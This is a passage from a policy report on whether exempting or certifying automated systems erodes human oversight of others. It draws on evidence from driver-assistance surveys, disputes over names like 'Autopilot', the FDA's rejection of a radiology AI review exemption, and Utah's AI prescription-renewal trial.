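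Rules requiring human oversight of AI are harder to enforce than speed limits or mask rules. An officer can measure a car's speed in a second, and an observer at a shop door can see whether a customer is wearing a mask. It takes much more effort to find out whether a doctor looked closely at a scan or just clicked "approve". Marion County's experience with the state mandate suggests that an enforced rule can survive when a similar rule lapses, but this gives little reassurance where nobody checks whether human reviewers are doing their job.

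Lave's explanation also depends on earlier enforcement. Police chiefs had officers to move to other roads only because federal rules had tied so many of them to the safest ones. An organisation that barely supervises its AI systems has little attention to shift from certified systems to uncertified ones.

People may also be more careful when mistakes can hurt them. Speeding drivers risk their own lives, and unvaccinated people without masks risk infection. Even so, van Benthem estimates that raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph cost society two to seven times what it gained, while many drivers came out ahead because others bore much of the cost of accidents and pollution. An official who approves a benefits decision without reading it usually bears almost none of the harm. Spillover could therefore be larger in such work than on the roads. Someone who stops watching a partly automated car,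 by contrast, can still be hurt in a crash.

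## Driver assistance on the road: what owners do and what regulators did about names

Some drivers stop watching the road despite the risk of a crash. In 2021 IIHS surveyed Americans who regularly used Level 2 systems, which require the driver to keep watching the road. More than half of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable not watching the road while the car drove.

In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 604 owners of cars with Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, by phone and online, between January and November 2021. They left out people who never or almost never used their system. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, while the other two required hands on the wheel at all times.

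| | Super Cruise (200 owners) | Autopilot (202) | ProPILOT Assist (202) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable not watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Text at least sometimes, system on / off | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds at least sometimes, on / off | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |
| Think it safe to look away that long, on / off | 76% / 9% | 36% / 4% | 27% / 5% |
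| Men | 68% | 71% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 4% | 25% | 13% |
| 55 or older | 61% | 31% | 51% |

General Motors, which developed Super Cruise, lets drivers using it take their hands off the wheel but still requires them to watch the road. Super Cruise users were the most likely to feel comfortable not watching the road, even though a camera in the car checks where they look. If the hands-free permission caused this, then relaxing one duty weakened another. But an effect within a single car would not by itself show that relaxing oversight of certified cars weakens oversight of uncertified ones.

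The permission can't be the whole explanation, because Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist had the same rule about hands and their users still differed by 30 points. Mueller and colleagues suggest that how each system responds to steering may matter. ProPILOT Assist keeps working while the driver steers within the lane, so the driver stays involved. Autopilot's lane centring switches off when the driver turns the wheel more than slightly, which may discourage people from steering. Marketing may also contribute. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes television commercials in which Super Cruise drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song.

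The owners also differed. Age probably does not explain the high figures, since Super Cruise users were mostly over 55 and Autopilot users were the youngest group. Sex could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Even if every man and no woman felt comfortable looking away, the difference in the share of men would produce a gap of only 16 points between Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users, and the actual gap was 41 points. For Autopilot, the same calculation gives at most 19 of the 30 points. Other differences between owners, such as enthusiasm for technology, could explain more. So could the survey method, since 90% of Super Cruise users answered by phone and two-thirds of Autopilot users answered online. Mueller and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of the drivers.

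Comparing the same people with the system on and off removes some of this difficulty. Autopilot users were the most likely to text even with the system off, so they may take more risks in general. But when the system was on, the share who texted rose by 26 percentage points among Autopilot users, 35 among Super Cruise users and 9 among ProPILOT Assist users.

Most users who felt comfortable looking away were thinking of free-flowing motorway traffic. Of the Autopilot users who felt comfortable doing so, 43% also named slow local roads, which is about 18% of all Autopilot users surveyed. Nearly half of the Autopilot users, and about a quarter of each of the other groups, said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to step in. The most recent time this happened, about three-quarters of the affected Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users had at least one hand on the wheel, compared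 with only 53% of the affected Super Cruise users.

Warnings from the car had mixed results. Among drivers who were warned while busy with something else, about a third of those with Autopilot or ProPILOT Assist said they did such things less often afterwards, compared with 7% of those with Super Cruise. In each group, between 10% and 19% said they did them more often, perhaps because they had learned how long the car would wait.

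All of this is self-reported, and a driver may feel comfortable looking away without often doing it.

### What cameras recorded over four weeks

Filming drivers avoids this weakness. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent two Volvo S90s to 29 people from the Boston area, for four weeks each, between November 2016 and May 2019. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system meant to be used with at least one hand on the wheel. Analysts recorded the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent using a phone or the car's screen, eating, grooming or handling objects. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

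| Share of driving time with such a distraction | Without automation, weeks 1–2 | Without automation, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second fortnight, their distraction with the system more than tripled. People seem to watch an unfamiliar system closely and then stop, as the theory of practical drift predicts. But the samples are tiny. Neither group used Pilot Assist for more than three hours in total, and the increase was statistically significant only in group B.

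From the start, group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they drove with Pilot Assist. They had heard an introduction that stressed the system's benefits, while the other two groups had heard more about its limits. This result resembles that of the "AutonoDrive" experiment, in which enthusiastic material made people more confident. But group C also had newer software and drove more than twice as long as either of the other groups, so the introduction may not be why its drivers were distracted.

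The columns for driving without automation are a more direct test of spillover. If people get used to looking away from the road during assisted driving and carry that habit into ordinary driving, their distraction should rise there too. The odds of distraction without automation were higher in the second fortnight than in the first by 39% in group A and 53% in group C, and both increases were statistically significant. In group B the odds fell by 13%, which could be chance.

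Nobody in the study drove the Volvo for four weeks with the automation disabled, so there is nothing to compare these increases with. Drivers may have got used to a borrowed car or forgotten the cameras. Groups A and B also used Pilot Assist for about the same number of hours, yet distraction in ordinary driving rose in one group and fell in the other, which is hard to explain if the system was the cause. A better test would film people in their own unassisted cars before and after the loan, and include a second group who borrowed a Volvo without the feature. Steering by hand forces some attention, so a habit of distraction that persisted in ordinary driving would probably persist in a Level 2 car as well.

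Some evidence points the other way. Reagan and colleagues cite McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers before and after six weeks with a partly automated car. After the six weeks, driving with the automation took more mental effort than driving without it. Using the system took less effort than in the first test only on simple stretches of motorway. But telling drivers to stay alert is not always enough. Reagan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers knew they had to watch for the automation to fail, but took up other activities and did not recover in time when it did.

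A member of Congress has alleged more extreme misuse. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transport secretary in September, citing 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many journeys went unfilmed. Seventeen date from 2026, but that could reflect more cars with the software or more people filming as easily as more drivers sleeping.

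### California and the word "Autopilot"

In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over marketing that began in May 2021. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the company had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its advertising and had described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department said the cars could not drive without supervision then and still cannot.

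At an early hearing, Tesla's lawyers defended the company by pointing to its many notices that drivers must supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and rejected this defence in November, finding that both names were misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the ruling, which places Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading buyers through deliberate ambiguity.

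The judge proposed to suspend Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. By 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the word in its Californian marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

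Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV had never proved that the names misled consumers (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). Whatever its legal merits, this is a fair point about the evidence on oversight. Teoh's telephone survey showed that the name Autopilot gives people the wrong idea, but the ruling doesn't show how much less Tesla owners watched the road because of the name. Buyers also see different advertising, and a federal appeals court broke up a class action against Tesla because there was no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*).

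Changing a product's name does not change the rest of its advertising. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how Tesla promoted Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to older people this year. One video follows a 93-year-old woman on road trips and errands, and in another post Tesla promises that the system "can give you back your freedom". Tesla says on its own support page that none of its features can replace an attentive driver. Brian White, an injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would gain most from a car that drives itself are often the least able to supervise one.

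### Europe and China

European regulators have a stronger position because a manufacturer needs their approval before it can sell the system. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that in April Dutch regulators approved a version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that is more restrictive than the American one, and added that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". In October, while seeking approval in other European countries, Tesla began to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the old name on its American one.

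The Dutch decision permits the sale of the system but does not change the driver's duty to watch the road. A driver who hears only that the authorities have approved the system could easily miss this, so the regulators' added sentence is useful. The confusion exists even without such approval. Mueller and colleagues note that people in the United States commonly believe the government has vetted the Level 2 systems on sale there, which it has not. Drivers who believe this already treat an uncertified system as a certified one.

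The term "assisted" may still leave some drivers unsure what they have to do, as "assist" did in the AgeLab survey, but it at least implies that a person is driving.

The British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2025) describes how China tightened its rules on driver assistance in early 2025. In February, China's industry ministry prohibited names and marketing that present driver assistance as autonomous driving. On 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed while in a mode called "Navigation on Autopilot", killing three students. On 16 April, the ministry told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" or "intelligent driving".

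Xiaomi then renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro", and other companies made similar changes. The first rule came before the crash, so the crash explains the speed of the second step better than it explains the policy as a whole. In China, in California and on Tesla's European websites, manufacturers changed their wording within months of pressure from a regulator. Names are therefore among the easier things to correct, though habits that owners have already formed may take much longer to change.

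### Eight reserved terms in Britain

Britain has tied its rules on names to an exemption. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a procedure for authorising vehicles that drive themselves, and it distinguishes them from other vehicles by human oversight. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to step in immediately.

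From 7 January 2027, businesses may use eight terms only for vehicles on the right side of that line. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists them:

- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

The ban includes other grammatical forms, such as "drives itself". "Automated" and "autonomous" are banned only as descriptions of the whole vehicle, so a company can still advertise "autonomous emergency braking". A company can use the terms freely only for vehicles that the government has authorised under the 2024 Act or listed as self-driving under a 2018 law. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), no driver assistance system qualifies, however advanced.

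The Act contains two offences. Section 78 covers the use of the listed terms, and section 79, the "confusion" offence, covers any commercial message likely to make drivers think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself.

| | Section 78: restricted terms | Section 79: confusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the business did | Used one of the eight terms for an unauthorised vehicle | Sent a message likely to confuse drivers, in any words or pictures |
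| What it was promoting | A vehicle, or equipment or software for one | Any product or service, including insurance |
| Likelihood of confusion | Irrelevant | Essential |
| Defence of having taken all reasonable care to avoid confusion | Only for advertising aimed at other countries | Yes |
| Example | "Self-driving, under human supervision" | A film of an unauthorised car moving with nobody at the wheel |

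Each offence carries an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Both apply only to messages aimed at people who will use the vehicle on the road, so a company may still talk to its investors about self-driving technology.

Section 78 is stricter than the Californian decision. In California, Tesla satisfied the DMV partly by adding "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". The Department for Transport's examples suggest that this would be an offence in Britain, because a caveat does not excuse a restricted term. Describing self-driving as a future capability would not help either. Even a television advertisement truthfully stating that the maker has applied for authorisation "to allow it to drive itself" would break the law. The department reasons that viewers don't absorb the exact meaning of every claim and may remember only that the car was mentioned together with self-driving.

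"Autopilot", the most disputed name in the industry, is not on the list of banned terms. The Department for Transport thought companies might be able to use such brand names without misleading anyone, so it left them to section 79, which lets a court consider the overall effect of the marketing in each case.

The government gave three reasons for the rules. Misleading marketing undermines the authorisation process, because a company could claim that its cars drive themselves without submitting them for approval. It also endangers people on the road and damages trust. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a 2026 policy paper in which the department argued that overselling driver assistance reduces trust in authorised vehicles as well. Officials were thus worried about effects in both directions between certified and uncertified systems.

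The first reason matters most for spillover. Because Parliament had decided to let some cars drive without supervision, it placed new limits on the makers of all other cars, which is the opposite of institutional drift. The reserved words also give manufacturers another reason to seek authorisation, since only then can they call their cars self-driving.

Reserving "self-driving" for authorised cars makes the word a kind of certificate, which helps only if drivers know that the law reserves it. The department's own research gives little reason to expect that they will. In its 2023 survey of 4,027 people, half were unsure whether a car could legally drive itself in Britain, and the rest split almost evenly between yes and no. Participants in the same project described the new legal vocabulary as a "minefield". Drivers in an earlier study understood the Highway Code's explanation of the difference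 between self-driving and driver assistance when they read it closely, but said they didn't usually consult the Code.

The department concluded that drivers learn the difference between assistance and self-driving from the media, advertising and branding. The two offences restrict advertising and branding but not news reports, so an accurate report about an authorised car could still make the owner of an unauthorised one less attentive.

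### Misuse came before the exemption

The inattentive owners in the IIHS survey are very unlikely to be evidence that approving self-driving cars weakens oversight of the rest, because the inattention came before the approval. Tesla began to offer Autopilot on its 2014 models. Federal investigators found that driver inattention played a major part in several fatal crashes of partly automated cars, the first near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. Germany approved Drive Pilot in December 2021. By then IIHS had finished its survey, and the last of the Boston drivers had returned their Volvos two and a half years earlier.

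Japan had approved one Level 3 car, a Honda, in November 2020, and some American owners may have read about it or about pilot schemes for driverless taxis. But no private car on sale in the United States was exempt from driver supervision. Other reasons are enough to explain why owners stopped watching their systems. The systems worked well most of the time, watching them was dull, and some advertising suggested that it was unnecessary.

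A defender of the spillover theory could reply that people were responding to an exemption they expected or wrongly believed in. Tesla told buyers that their cars would one day drive themselves. In a 2018 survey of 1,567 car owners in seven countries, which the Department for Transport cites, 71% thought they could already buy a car that drives itself, and 11% said they would be tempted to take a short nap while using an assistance system. If a false belief in an exemption affects drivers in the same way as a real exemption, spillover can begin before any regulator acts. But a real approval would then change fewer people's beliefs, so its own effect should be smaller.

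It could still make the false belief harder to correct. A safety campaign can simply say "No car on sale can drive itself" until a few cars can, on certain roads and at certain speeds. The campaign then has to explain which ones, and a driver who has misunderstood can point to real examples.

The German approval doesn't seem to have made more British drivers believe that they could buy a self-driving car. In 2018, 53% believed this, and when the research company Thatcham repeated the question in 2022, after the approval, 52% did. This evidence is weak, though. If the seven countries had samples of equal size, the 2018 figure rests on only about 220 people, so a rise of several points could have gone undetected. Many British drivers had probably never heard of the approval. The surveys also measured only beliefs, and drivers' attention can change while their beliefs stay the same.

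Misuse was already common early on, which also limits how much damage an exemption could do. If 42% of regular Autopilot users were already comfortable not watching the road, an approval elsewhere could make at most the other 58% comfortable with it. Among ProPILOT Assist users, 88% could still become comfortable with it. Spillover might therefore do the most harm among more careful owners, whose habits get the least attention from regulators and the press.

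### What has happened since the first approvals

Regulators have now approved some cars to drive themselves, and robotaxis operate in several cities. The IIHS survey and the Boston trial both ended too early to show whether this has changed what owners of Level 2 cars do. The videos of apparently sleeping drivers are recent, but they come without a rate or a comparison group. The renaming of Autopilot is also recent, but the DMV's announcements cover Tesla's marketing and don't measure how attentive its customers are.

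Tesla would be a good company to study. It runs robotaxis in Austin and sells a supervised system to private owners under the same brand, so an owner there may see Teslas working as taxis and conclude that their own car needs less watching. Its cars already use a camera to check whether the driver is paying attention. Researchers could measure how the number of warnings per hour of assisted driving changed for Austin owners after the robotaxis arrived, and compare that with the change over the same period in a similar city without robotaxis. Software updates would usually reach both cities at about the same time, so the comparison would remove much of their effect. Tesla would have to share the data, or a regulator would have to demand it.

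Britain offers another opportunity, because its changes will come one at a time. The government expects the first pilot taxi services to carry passengers before the end of 2026. The limits on names begin in January 2027, and the department aims to have the full authorisation scheme running in the second half of that year. A study that filmed a few hundred owners of Level 2 cars throughout this period could separate the effect of the new names from the effect of the first authorised cars, provided filming started before January 2027.

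## Medical devices: who may skip review, and what the FDA decided

The main dispute over exempting medical AI was about whether a company may sell a product that the FDA has not examined. It shows how a regulator responds when a company asks it to let one product's approval count for the next, which is one way institutional drift could start. Radiologists would still have had to read every scan, whereas nobody inside a car will have to supervise it once Britain authorises it to drive itself. The dispute therefore can't show whether clinicians neglect uncertified systems.

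### How the FDA clears and exempts devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices must follow only general rules, such as good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, which include the radiology software in this dispute, must also meet "special controls", such as performance standards for their type. Class III devices, including many that keep people alive, need premarket approval, a much deeper review. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval and 20 hours on each 510(k) review, according to older figures in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, a proposal by HHS, the FDA's parent department.

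Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance:

1. The maker chooses a similar device that is already legally on sale.
2. It sends the FDA a description of the new device, with its intended use, labelling and performance data.
3. The FDA compares the two devices, and can put the review on hold until the maker supplies missing evidence.
4. If the FDA finds the new device "substantially equivalent" to the old one, the maker may sell it.

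Under FDA rules, this finding "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". Patients and clinicians who see "FDA cleared" may well assume that the FDA has approved the device.

An exemption removes this procedure for a whole type of device. The FDA can propose one itself or respond to a petition. It must publish the request, accept comments for 60 days and decide within 120 days of publication. If it does not answer a petition within 180 days of receiving it, the petition succeeds automatically. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency generally considers four things:

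- whether the device has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks;
- whether experts know which characteristics make it safe and effective;
- whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone, or the change would add little risk;
- whether changes would be likely to move the device into another class.

Under the third factor, the better clinicians are at catching a device's errors, the stronger the case for letting its makers skip review before sale. An exemption granted for this reason depends on human oversight, and it would no longer be justified if clinicians became careless about checking.

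### What Harrison.ai asked for

In October 2025 the software maker Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA, through the consultancy Rubrum Advising, to exempt four types of radiology software from review. Under the proposal, a company that already had one suitable clearance could have sold further products without new clearances.

| Type of software | What it does | Earlier clearance required |
|---|---|---|
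| Detection | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Diagnosis | Scores a suspicious spot that the user has picked out, to help diagnose cancer | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Does both, for example for fractures | Detection, diagnosis or combined |
| Triage | Alerts staff to scans that look urgent | Triage |

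These types made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

Under the petition's conditions, makers would have had to monitor each product's performance after sale and sell it only to sites that trained their staff. The main users would have had to be able to read the images without the software. All the existing special controls, inspections and recall rules would have stayed in force, and makers could still have chosen the normal 510(k) route. But the certificate would have covered only the maker's earlier product, and the exempt product would not have needed any independent test before sale.

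Harrison.ai argued that the current system makes patients wait longer. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, by the company, says that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, by Carey, reports the petition's claim that makers often cut down their products for the American market. Harrison.ai describes systems that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, but its own nine American clearances cover 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain scans. At that rate, 100 findings would take about 70 clearances. HHS put the cost of preparing each submission at between $100,000 and $4 million, so the total would be at least $7 million. This is a rough figure because one submission can cover several findings, but the expense explains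 why a company might leave most of them out.

Part of the saving would have come from cheaper tests. The regulations require most of this software to improve its users' performance. The FDA commonly recommends that companies show this through studies in which several radiologists read the same set of cases, although the regulations do not explicitly require such studies. An exempt company would have had more freedom to choose another method, as the American College of Radiology explained to its members.

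### Whether one product can vouch for another

The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, wanted much tighter conditions on the exemption but did not reject the petition outright. It feared "strategic" submissions, in which a company gets a simple product cleared just so that a more complex or less mature one can qualify for the exemption. It argued that experience with flat chest X-rays should not count towards software for three-dimensional CT scans, but that experience with chest CT could count towards abdominal CT.

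The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It pointed out that software can work well in one hospital and badly in another, even for the same task, so a company's success with mammograms is weak evidence that its lung nodule software works. Doctors would have had to rely on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence". Earlier experiments looked at whether users transfer trust from a tested product to an untested one, whereas the exemption would have built that transfer into law.

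The exemption would also have given clinicians more checking to do without more time or money, so it would not have freed any attention for other systems. According to the College, radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for testing and monitoring AI. Large hospitals might manage the extra work, but small practices would mostly have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. They would also have had less information, because exempt products would not have FDA clearance summaries, the public's main source on how these products perform.

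The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, raised an older case in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). American clinics widely adopted software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms before there was good evidence that it helped patients. Later studies found that it led to more false alarms and more callbacks for further tests, without clearly reducing deaths. In a large 2015 study, the software did not improve cancer detection, and some radiologists found a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

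This is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but it is weaker support for 510(k) review in particular, because such software had to pass FDA review before sale and still came into wide use without proven benefit. The Center also criticised the FDA's test for exemptions. It argued that nobody can tell whether a device type has a "significant history" of problems, because reporting of harm is often voluntary and good studies after sale are rare.

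### Why the FDA refused

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026, a few weeks before it would have succeeded automatically. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the comments had opposed it. Al-Faruque (2026) adds in *This Week at FDA* that the agency considered the exemption against the public interest and beyond its legal powers.

The FDA rejected the idea that an earlier clearance shows a company can be trusted with its next product. A company may hold a clearance without having experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device. Detecting a suspicious spot and scoring one also require different tests, so a clearance for detection does not show that a company can do scoring.

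The FDA supported this with its own records. Over several years, it had put every submission under one product code for detection or diagnosis software on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those companies already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, that the FDA's demands should be reconsidered. A hold shows only that the agency wanted more from the company, and some of the products may have been safe, so the figure doesn't prove either side right. But it weakens the petition's claim that a company with one clearance knows how to test its next product to the FDA's satisfaction.

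Another reason the FDA gave was that a doctor often does not know the right answer when the software gives its own. With a screening mammogram, for example, it may take a biopsy to find out whether a marked spot is cancer. The FDA was responding to the petition's claim that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors sometimes accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses even after making a diagnosis themselves, which supports the FDA's point.

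Even the errors that radiologists catch might not reach the FDA. According to the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes their own conclusion and moves on. The petition would have let manufacturers decide which safeguards suited each product's risk, and it included no way for the FDA to assess their choices.

The FDA suggested predetermined change control plans instead. A maker describes in advance how it intends to update a product, and can then make those updates without a new submission each time. The FDA therefore sees a plan for the particular product rather than trusting the company in general. The radiological society wants such plans to be compulsory. Harrison.ai says these plans don't solve its problem, because a product that looks for 100 findings still has to meet the same standard of evidence at the start. In June, the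 FDA (2026) published an order classifying a type of image-measuring software with a change control plan, so it is at least developing the alternative it suggested.

### An earlier and much broader proposal

Harrison.ai's petition built on an idea from the first Trump administration. In April 2020, to help hospitals during the pandemic, the FDA temporarily stopped requiring new reviews for some changes to imaging devices it had already cleared (AuntMinnie's *FDA proposal to relax 510(k) rules on AI raises eyebrows* describes the policy). On 15 January 2021, in the administration's last week, HHS proposed permanently exempting 84 types of device from review, including all the radiology software later named in the petition. The exemptions would have covered new products, even from companies with no earlier clearance.

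HHS based its case on the number of harm reports in an FDA database. A later petition from Harrison.ai covered six product codes, the FDA's labels for subtypes of device. Five had no reports in ten years, and the sixth had one. Vaughan described similar reasoning at NASA.

Three months later the new administration withdrew the plan. HHS and FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) explains that a device may have few reports because few people use it, and that a wrong reading can mislead a doctor without anyone reporting it. For 50 of the device types, HHS had looked only at reported deaths. One of these had no reported deaths but 52 reported injuries. The notice also said there was no evidence that HHS had consulted or told the FDA before publishing the proposal.

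Device and digital health companies had also largely opposed the exemptions, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Their opposition may have been partly self-interested. HHS had argued that review protects established companies by making it expensive for newcomers to enter the market. Harrison.ai's version would have suited established companies better, since they could have skipped reviews that newcomers still faced.

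The second proposal was therefore much narrower than the first, and it still failed. Slippery-slope arguments imply that each request would instead go a little further than the last.

### The software that the FDA did release from review

On 6 January 2026, less than three months before the refusal, the FDA loosened its rules for decision-support software, which suggests diagnoses or treatments to clinicians. Congress had decided in 2016 that some of this software is not a medical device. To be excluded, the software must work with medical information but not analyse images or signals from medical equipment. It must also advise a health professional who can check the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

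| Function | Before January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Giving one recommendation instead of a list | Needed review | The FDA does not enforce review if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Calculating a patient's risk score | Generally needed review | Free in some cases, such as the risk of a heart attack or similar event |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Unclear | May be free if a clinician is involved |
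| Advising on urgent decisions | Needed review | Still needs review |
| Analysing the image itself | Needed review | Still needs review |

The software must also meet the other conditions, none of which requires a certificate, an earlier clearance or an outside test. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists software that lacks verification and validation among the FDA's examples of software that remains a device. Developers therefore have to test their products, but nobody checks the tests before sale. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that software outside the definition of a device is also exempt from the FDA's rules that apply after sale.

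The FDA refused Harrison.ai's request, although the company had offered an earlier clearance, monitoring and training. Makers of decision-support software didn't have to offer any of these. Both decisions depend on whether a clinician can check the software's answer, so they are more consistent than they look. A doctor can compare a suggested drug with a treatment guideline, but can't confirm a possible tumour on a mammogram by looking harder. Like the filter in the EU's AI Act, the American rule depends on the software's task, not its reliability.

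The weak point is that a doctor who can check a recommendation may not do so. Giving only one recommendation may make this worse, since a list of options at least forces the doctor to choose. The FDA's new guidance still warns about automation bias, although Cooley complains that the only source it cites is a 2004 aeronautics article.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulation and notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* calls the FDA's recent actions a significant shift and adds that the next day the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The FDA did not justify the change by the success of certified products, so if doctors now check decision-support software less,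 the cause will be a different kind of exemption from the one this report examines.

### Devices that work without a clinician

The FDA has also approved some AI to work without a clinician's reading, which fully exempts it from human oversight. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. In a trial of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

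The first authorisation created a new type of device with its own special controls, and competitors had to go through 510(k) clearance to enter the market, as EyeArt did in 2020. More patients now get a result that no clinician has read, but the FDA has reviewed the systems that produce these results. The increase is therefore an intended effect of certification rather than spillover to uncertified systems.

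We don't know whether oversight of other software in the same clinics changed. A nurse used to passing on the retina system's results without a doctor's review might do the same with a program whose results a doctor is supposed to confirm. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the other program's output and comparing how often staff catch them before and after a clinic installs a retina system.

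The closest evidence is about use beyond the approved purpose. The American College of Radiology says makers' descriptions of the intended users are sometimes vague and do not distinguish trained physicians from other staff. This seems to happen partly when a hospital installs software across its whole organisation. The College warns that it can lead to uses that meaningfully change the software's risk. For example, triage software only moves urgent scans up the queue, but someone without radiology training might assume a scan is normal because there was no alert.

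Such misuse weakens oversight of a product that the FDA has cleared only for supervised use. Vague labelling is enough to explain the misuse, and the College neither links it to the approval of autonomous systems nor gives any figures.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of physicians

Utah is trying something closer to the exemption in question, reducing human oversight as a system passes tests. In January 2026 the state approved a 12-month trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The trial covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum. State and federal law would not normally allow this. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press'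 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, physicians review prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, but HLTH (2026) describes this phase as a check of 10% of cases, followed later by random audits. Most accounts say the first phase covers 250 cases in total, but Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 for each class of drug, which would be a much more demanding test.

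The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected in April that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that the state had not consulted it before making the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the second phase would begin only after the system had shown consistent safety. In July, the board still wanted the trial halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

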